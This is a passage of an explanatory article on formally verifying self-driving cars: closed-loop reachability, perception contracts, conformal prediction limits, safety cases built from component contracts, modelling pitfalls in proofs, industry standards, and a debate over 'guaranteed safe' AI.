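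A car's steering also affects the next image, and so the next steering command. Suppose the car is *e* metres from the lane centre, and at each step it removes half of the offset that its network estimates. The estimate may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. The new offset is

*e* − (*e* + error)/2 = *e*/2 − error/2.

A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre is still within 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres after one step, and so after any number of steps. If the same errors moved the car 0.1 metres at each step without being corrected, it could leave its lane in seven steps. A limit on the error alone doesn't distinguish between these two cars.

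Closed-loop verification checks the steering network together with the car's motion. A verification tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the network's output over the whole set, and uses the equations of motion to compute the next set. It repeats these steps for the whole period that engineers want to check.

Small losses of precision build up over many steps. A tool in the lane example could make the same mistake that interval arithmetic makes with the shared x, by treating the offset and the correction as unrelated. It would then calculate that the offset could reach 0.4 metres after one step and 0.7 after two. The computed set would already extend beyond the lane, although the real car never gets more than 0.2 metres from the centre.

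Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, show the effect in a planner with 756 neurons. Its simulated paths stayed close together, but the computed set grew without limit. Nath and colleagues say closed-loop tools are practical for networks of up to a few hundred neurons, far smaller than the networks that Ghalan and colleagues checked one image at a time.

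### Verifying plans from a large network

Generative motion planners, which learn to produce whole paths, can have millions of adjustable settings. Nath and colleagues fix one of the planner's plans and verify only a small network that steers a robot along it. In most of their tests, this network has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. A verification tool computes where the robot could be at each of 100 steps, given a range of starting positions and disturbances. If all these positions avoid the obstacles and the final ones are at the goal, the plan goes into a library. The robot later follows whichever stored plan is closest to the planner's latest proposal.

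In simulations of a small drone moving in two dimensions, 78.5% of 126 plans from one planner were safe when the drone followed them directly. When the small network corrected the drone's path, 94.4% were safe. Every plan in the library was safe from the chosen starting positions, because the library contained only plans that had passed the check. In another test, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned paths for a simulated wheeled robot, and only 16% of 50 attempts were safe without the check.

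The computed sets can also reveal dangers that random testing rarely finds. For one plan, a million simulations produced only seven collisions, while the computed set overlapped the obstacle at once. Nath and colleagues treat the overlap as proof that a collision is possible, but the set is deliberately too large. The overlap alone could therefore have been a false alarm, but the seven simulated collisions confirm the danger.

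Verification took about 100 seconds for a simple model of a wheeled robot and 36 minutes for a drone moving in three dimensions. The obstacles stayed still, and their positions were known. On a road, the tool would also need reachable sets for other road users, and a stored plan might stop being safe as soon as one of them moved.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes a tool that computes many reachable sets in parallel, quickly enough to use during planning. Engineers can also use it during training to penalise networks whose reachable sets grow too large, which makes the finished network easier to verify. The tests covered pushing objects and flying drones, with up to 72 state variables, but not driving cars. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that formal verification of end-to-end driving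 networks is much less developed than benchmark testing.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Even a fast tool for very large networks would need a precisely defined set of inputs to check. Nobody can write an equation for "every image containing a pedestrian" the way an engineer can for a car's motion, because people appear at different distances, in different clothes and light, and often partly hidden. A million photographs would be only a sample of those images. If another trained network were used to define a pedestrian, its mistakes would become part of the definition.

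Researchers have tried three ways round the problem.

| Approach | What the guarantee covers | What engineers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Defined image changes | Every image in a family built from known images | The family includes the images a camera would record |
| Perception contract | Every drive in which perception errors stay within stated limits | The errors do stay within those limits |
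| Conformal prediction | At least a stated share of drives, such as 95% | New drives come from the same conditions as the sampled ones |

The researchers in the steering study found it hard to define the image changes they used well. They first tried a standard formula for fog, which matched CARLA's fog images fairly closely, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

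The blends also need checking. In the standard formula, contrast falls with both distance and fog density. An object that keeps 1% of its contrast in full fog would keep 10% at half the density, but about 50% in a half-and-half blend of the clear and foggy images. A proof over the blends therefore covers images that real half-strength fog would not produce, and may miss images that it would produce. Engineers could test whether this affects steering by rendering fog at several densities and comparing the network's steering on those images with its steering on the blends.

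For pedestrians, the method could prove that a network keeps detecting one particular person as the light fades, but the proof wouldn't cover a different person on another street.

### Contracts that limit perception errors

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois avoids describing images at all. A perception contract states how far the perception system's estimates may be from the truth. For each true state *x* of the car, it gives a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, set out two conditions:

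- Conformance: in every state and environment the contract covers, the system's actual estimate is in *M*(*x*).
- Correctness: if the car is in a safe state and its controller acts on any estimate in *M*(*x*), the car's next state is also safe.

In the lane example, suppose the contract accepts any estimate within *r* metres of the true offset. If the car is at the edge of the 0.668-metre margin, its next offset is at most 0.334 + *r*/2 metres, so it stays in its lane as long as *r* is no more than 0.668. Real contracts can allow larger errors in some states, such as when the car is near the middle of its lane.

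This makes the proof much smaller. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) applies the idea to LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in 512 × 256-pixel images. The controller uses only two numbers from those images: the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. Engineers can then prove correctness with established methods for control systems, without analysing the network.

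Conformance is the weak point. Mitra and colleagues explain that a network verifier can't check it because the contract compares the network's estimate with the true position, which is not one of the network's inputs. Researchers therefore test conformance on recorded or simulated drives. In one method Mitra and colleagues describe, a program searches the contracts that keep the car safe for the one that best fits the data. If perception sometimes makes an error too large for any safe contract, the proof of correctness is still valid but doesn't cover that error.

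Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares a contract to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit will never speed. But the driver has to know that 5 mph is the largest error, and Mitra told the magazine his group can provide only a "statistical guarantee" that a network stays within its limits.

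A contract can also help set the operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and try to find a contract that meets both requirements. If they can't, they narrow the range and try again. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this procedure to find ranges of daylight and sun angle in which an automated aircraft landing system was safe.

Miao and colleagues tried using contracts while a simulated car was driving. Because the true state is unknown during driving, they work backwards from the estimate to all the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the camera system estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away and might be wrong by up to 5 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 25 metres.

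The researchers tested the correction on a camera-based cruise control system in various weather conditions and on different roads. It prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had failed, and those drives took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 violations to imperfect conformance. They used another neural network to learn the set of possible states from data, and that network's errors were sometimes larger than the set allowed for. Because the test included only scenarios in which the original system had failed, the 73% success rate doesn't measure how often the corrected car would be safe in ordinary driving.

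A contract protects a car only if it covers the errors that matter. A useful contract on position would have ruled out the Cruise software's error about where the woman was. In Tempe, the problem was the changing labels, so a contract that covered only Elaine Herzberg's position could have held until the impact. A contract for pedestrians also has to cover people the system fails to detect, for whom it produces no estimate.

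### Limits that hold with a stated probability

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. Suppose engineers record 99 drives and note the largest perception error in each. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and use the 95th as the limit. If the next drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The chance that it exceeds the limit is therefore at most 5%.

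With *N* recorded drives and an accepted failure rate *α*, the limit is the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, but it requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. A new drive in fog would not be exchangeable with drives recorded on dry days.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines these limits with closed-loop verification. One of its two test systems was a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that used a laser scanner to take a corner. Most of the car's perception errors occurred near the corner. A single limit for the whole track would have had to allow for those errors on the straight as well, so the researchers divided the track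 into as many as nine regions, each with its own limit. They split the accepted 5% failure rate among the regions. The chance that at least one limit fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so the overall guarantee remains 95%.

They simulated 4,000 drives of five seconds each and kept half of them for testing. In their best version for the racing car, errors stayed within the limits in 97.5% of test drives. The computed set stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the best version of an earlier method whose limits vary with time. Verification took 212 hours, and the total area of the computed sets shrank by only 0.5%. The sets shrank more, by 21%, for the other system, a simulated car that has to climb a hill using camera images.

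For the hill-climbing car, Geng and colleagues blurred the camera images to test whether the guarantee would hold in changed conditions. The network had trained on sharp images, but they set the limits using drives with the same blur as the test drives. The result shows that conformal prediction can give valid limits for a network working in unfamiliar conditions, as long as engineers have sampled those conditions, but not that limits set on sharp images would hold on blurred ones. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses that problem by following verification with a check in the environment where the system will operate, and it gives a probabilistic guarantee for each stage.

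A 95% guarantee is weak for a road vehicle. It allows the errors to exceed their limits in one five-second drive out of 20, or about once every 100 seconds. Most of those errors might do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover them. *N* recorded drives can't support a failure rate below 1 in *N* + 1, so claiming one failure in a million five-second drives would require about a million recorded drives, or nearly 1,400 hours. That would still allow one failure for every 1,400 hours of driving, and a software update that changed the errors would require a new sample.

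## From proved parts to a claim about the whole car

A limit on a network's errors that holds in 95% of drives covers only one part of a car. Regulators and passengers want to know whether the whole car is safe enough. Developers try to answer this question with a safety case, which breaks the claim that the car is safe into narrower claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results, reviews or a proof.

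Jonas Krook, Yuvaraj Selvaraj, Wolfgang Ahrendt and Martin Fabian of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg have worked out how a proof can serve as that evidence. Krook and Selvaraj also worked for Zenseact, which develops driving software, so the group could try its methods on industrial code.

### What the tools proved and which errors they found

*Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Selvaraj, 2022) compares four verification tools. Selvaraj and his co-authors tried three of them on a lane-change program. The program had to obey a simple rule: the car changes lanes only towards the side it is indicating.

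The researchers translated the program by hand into models for Supremica and TLA+, two tools that search every state a model can reach. Both found a sequence of events that broke the rule, and reviews and simulation confirmed that the real program had the bug. The third tool, SPARK, checks source code directly. It failed to prove some of the researchers' statements about the code, and they needed detailed analysis to find out whether the code or the statements were wrong. A failed proof is therefore less useful to an engineer than a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

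For braking, which involves speeds and distances that change continuously, the group used KeYmaera X, the proof checker that Strauss and Mitsch applied to RSS. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) studies a simple safety controller that supervises a more complex one. At regular intervals, the simple controller checks whether the acceleration the complex one requests would still leave room to stop. If not, the simple controller brakes as hard as it can. The researchers proved five versions of this design safe.

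In one version, an obvious formula for the distance needed to stop turned out to be wrong. Suppose a car is moving at 1 metre per second, the safety controller checks once a second, and the complex controller requests gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared. The car stops after half a second, having travelled 25 centimetres. But the formula applies the braking for the full second, as if the car rolled backwards to where it started after stopping. If emergency braking is 8 metres per second squared, the formula gives a safe distance of only 6 centimetres. The car would therefore hit an obstacle 20 centimetres away, even though the manoeuvre had passed the safety check.

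A real controller checks much more often, which makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian also show that a small change to the model would have hidden the error. If the model required the car to be in a safe position only at the end of each full interval, KeYmaera X would accept the wrong formula as proved.

### How a faulty controller can pass

*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes two more modelling errors of this kind. In the first, the modelled surroundings adapt to the controller's mistakes. No car can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of it, so engineers reasonably assume that obstacles appear far enough away for the car to stop. But a carelessly written model may give the obstacle a new position at every step.

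A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop. Suppose an obstacle is 15 metres ahead and the controller does nothing for half a second. The obstacle is then only 10 metres away, too close for the car to stop, but the model moves it back to at least 12.5 metres, so even a controller that never brakes avoids every collision in that model.

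In the second error, the assumptions rule out every situation in which the controller would have to act. In the extreme case, they contradict each other, so the model contains no possible behaviour and any statement about its behaviour is true. As a less extreme example, if Uber had proved its planner safe on the assumption that nobody crosses between intersections, the proof could have been flawless but would not have covered Elaine Herzberg's crossing in Tempe.

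The researchers prove two theorems that guard against these errors. The theorems set conditions on the loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. If a model meets the conditions, neither error can lead to a false proof of safety. Selvaraj's thesis leaves other modelling errors to future work, so engineers still have to review what a model leaves out.

### Joining the parts with contracts

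A contract between components, such as the perception contracts for steering networks, states what each part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Fremont and colleagues expect that verifying a whole car with learned perception will require contracts, because the complete system is too complex to analyse at once.

The following invented example has three links. A pedestrian is standing in the lane, and a car approaches at 12 metres per second.

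| Part | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nothing blocks the view of the pedestrian within 40 metres | It reports the pedestrian from 40 metres onwards and overestimates the distance by at most 2 metres |
| Planner | Perception meets its guarantee | It requests braking of 4 metres per second squared before the reported distance falls below 27 metres, and keeps requesting it until the car stops |
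| Brakes | The road is dry | They deliver the requested braking within half a second |

When the planner requests braking, the true distance is at least 27 − 2 = 25 metres. The car needs

0.5 × 12 + 12²/8 = 24 metres

to stop, so it stops at least a metre short. Engineers can now test perception without the brakes and the brakes without perception, because the proof covers how they work together.

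The guarantees and assumptions have to match exactly. If the perception team delivered a system that overestimated distances by up to 4 metres, the car might have only 23 metres to stop in and might hit the pedestrian at almost 3 metres per second, even though the planner and the brakes both worked as designed.

Nenchev's *Challenges and remedies for developing safe automated driving functions* (2024) describes a similar chain from his work on motion planning at BMW. One part estimates the lane boundaries and their uncertainty, a planner chooses a path inside them, and a controller keeps the car on that path despite limited disturbances. He notes that engineers' proofs rarely cover more than the simpler functions, such as following a vehicle or keeping in a lane, and that these proofs use simple models of other road users.

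### When the first assumption holds 99.99% of the time

Suppose perception meets its contract in 99.99% of encounters with pedestrians. The proof still holds, but only for those encounters. If the planner, the brakes and the surroundings always behave as assumed, the chance of a collision in any one encounter is at most 1 in 10,000. If the planner and the brakes each fail to meet their contracts once in 100,000 encounters, the limit rises to 1.2 in 10,000. Adding the chances gives a valid limit even if the failures are related, for example because heavy rain affects both the cameras and the brakes.

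In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) build their argument the same way. They first use Swedish accident data to set an acceptable average time between collisions at each impact speed. They then divide the average time between encounters by this acceptable time to get the highest acceptable chance of a collision per encounter. A formal proof shows that a car whose parts meet their contracts never hits a pedestrian, and separate evidence has to show that the parts break their contracts rarely enough.

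The table applies their figures to a 50 km/h urban road, where they assume one encounter per 1,000 hours. The last column assumes that only perception can fail.

| Impact speed (km/h) | Shortest acceptable average time between impacts (hours) | Highest acceptable chance per encounter | Does 99.99% suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| 10 to 20 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
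| 20 to 30 | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | Just |
| 30 to 40 | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | Not by itself |
| Over 40 | 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | Not by itself |

Krook and colleagues work through only the easiest row, where the three parts may together fail once in 100 encounters. The last two rows are much harder to meet, because the proof puts no limit on how fast the car hits someone after a contract fails. A car whose perception misses a pedestrian altogether may not brake at all. The developer would have to make perception up to 100 times more reliable, or show that at most 1 failure in 100 leads to an impact above 40 km/h. The second option requires simulations or tests of the whole car, which the contracts were meant to reduce.

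A developer could also make the car drive more slowly. Krook and colleagues describe an earlier method that simulates a finished car's emergency braking and lowers its permitted speed until the risk is acceptable. In their example, a car travelling at 60 km/h has a 5% chance of an impact at 10 to 20 km/h in each encounter, and encounters happen once every 10,000 hours. That gives one such impact every 200,000 hours, which is five times the acceptable rate, so the car may not drive that fast there.

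The figure of 99.99% also needs evidence. By the earlier rule of 3/*r*, showing it with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Krook and colleagues point out that engineers can test perception largely on recordings, which they can reuse when other software changes. This is an advantage over testing the complete car, but the recordings have to resemble the encounters the car will have. Perception could also average 99.99% overall and be much less reliable for pedestrians in dark clothes at dusk.

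The unit of measurement also matters. If perception met its contract in 99.99% of camera frames instead of 99.99% of encounters, a car that processed ten frames a second would have a bad frame about every 17 minutes. Most would be harmless, but a per-frame rate couldn't be used as a per-encounter rate in a safety case.

Krook and colleagues use their example to show the structure of an argument, but it isn't evidence that any car is safe. They assume that a proof exists, arbitrarily divide the acceptable failures among the parts, and don't validate their assumption about pedestrians' speed. They also call for case studies of complex systems.

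### What standards and approval rules ask for

Selvaraj's thesis summarises the main industry standards as they stood in 2022. ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, grades hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. It recommends formal methods for parts with higher grades and makes no recommendation for or against them at lower grades. Selvaraj notes that the third criterion assumes a human driver who can react, which makes it a poor fit for a driverless car.

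ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, for example because their sensors can't give them a correct picture of the scene. UL 4600, written for vehicles without human supervision, sets out how to build a safety case from goals, arguments and evidence. It "highly recommends" formal methods, but none of the three standards requires a proof.

Legal duties vary by country, but none of the rules described here requires a formal proof. Under EU rules from 2022, a manufacturer seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle has to document its safety concept and have its safety management audited. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would require a safety case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark for self-driving cars. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.

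That seems sensible for now. If companies had a general duty to supply a proof, a company could meet it by proving something trivial, or by choosing assumptions under which its controller never has to act. Regulators would learn more by requiring companies to list every assumption behind a proof, with the evidence for each and the failure rate the company claims.

### Can anyone guarantee what happens on a road?

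David Dalrymple and his co-authors want to extend this kind of argument to AI in general. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe" AI, has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model.

Their best argument is that a proof, unlike testing, covers every situation in the model. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so other people can examine them. And if a simpler program can check each action the AI proposes, nobody needs to understand the AI's inner workings. TU Munich's online verification is close to a working example. Its world model is a set of limits on how road users move, its specification requires the car to stay out of every place they could reach, and its verifier checks each path before the car follows it.

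Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, replies that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. The tool checked for internal bugs, but it couldn't guarantee a safe landing or rule out a broken transistor. Dickson thinks models of the physical world are too rough, and measurements of its starting state too incomplete, to support strong guarantees about what an AI will do there. He considers self-driving cars a good test because companies have spent heavily on them and lives are at stake, and he points out that no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

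Both objections have partial answers in the case of driving. Reachable sets can be rough as long as they are large enough, and the car remeasures nearby positions and speeds at every check. Dickson accepts that guarantees about approximate models over short periods may be possible. A car can make such a guarantee useful for a whole journey by renewing it several times a second.

However, this works because engineers can put believable limits on speed and acceleration. They have no comparable guarantee that a camera network will detect every pedestrian, and the three-link example depends entirely on that guarantee. Dickson is therefore right to doubt the strongest claim, that a proof could guarantee a car will never hit anyone.

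His critique is weaker against narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and his co-authors also discuss machines that provably can't perform certain actions, such as DNA synthesisers that can't make particular pathogens. A similar rule for a car might be that it never moves while its software detects a school bus's extended stop arm, whatever a remote agent answers. Engineers could prove this about the control program without modelling a street. In Austin, the rule would have helped only if the Waymo car's cameras had detected the stop arm.

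### From a crash back to the proof

If a proof shows that a car can't hit a pedestrian while every contract and assumption holds, a collision means at least one of them failed or the proof rested on a faulty model. Krook and colleagues wrote their argument for use in approving cars, but investigators could use the same list of contracts and assumptions to organise their search for what failed. They would compare the reported distance with the true one, the planner's request with its rule, and the actual braking with the request. The table shows what they might find in the three-link example.

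| What failed | What investigators might find | What engineers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The planner received a distance of 26 metres and didn't request braking | Correct the code; the proof still stands |
| Assumption | Perception overestimated the distance by 5 metres, or the road was icy | Improve the part, restrict where the car drives, or repeat the proof with a weaker assumption |
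| Model | Every recorded condition held, but the model had left out a delay between perception and the planner | Correct the model, repeat the proof and recheck every other claim that used the model |
| Specification | The car met its specification and still caused harm | Decide what the car should have done, then write and prove a new requirement |

Assumptions and models can be hard to tell apart. An assumption is written down, so engineers can check it against a log, but model errors often come from something nobody thought to include. A specification can also have omissions. For example, a rule against hitting pedestrians doesn't cover a car that pulls over with someone underneath it, as a Cruise car did.

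A crash can also involve more than one failure. Uber published no proof for its car, but the same categories fit the Tempe crash. The software's prediction that Herzberg would stay still or travel along the lane was a false assumption. The one-second braking delay worked as Uber intended, so the fault was in Uber's specification. Investigators would still need replays to learn which of these failures mattered.

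It would help if the car checked its assumptions while driving. Fremont and colleagues describe tools that identify the conditions a safety guarantee depends on and express them in terms of what the sensors can measure. A runtime monitor can then detect violations, and investigators could start from its log. However, the tools need good models of the sensors, and the monitors must not raise too many false alarms.

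After the investigation, engineers have to update the proof as well as the car. If perception can only keep its distance error below 4 metres, the planner in the example has to request braking by 29 metres instead of 27. Engineers may also need to update the failure rate. If perception broke its contract three times in 5,000 encounters, the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to believe, because at that rate the chance of three or more failures is only about 1.4%. The developer should then withdraw the 99.99% figure and recalculate every claim in the safety case that relies on it.
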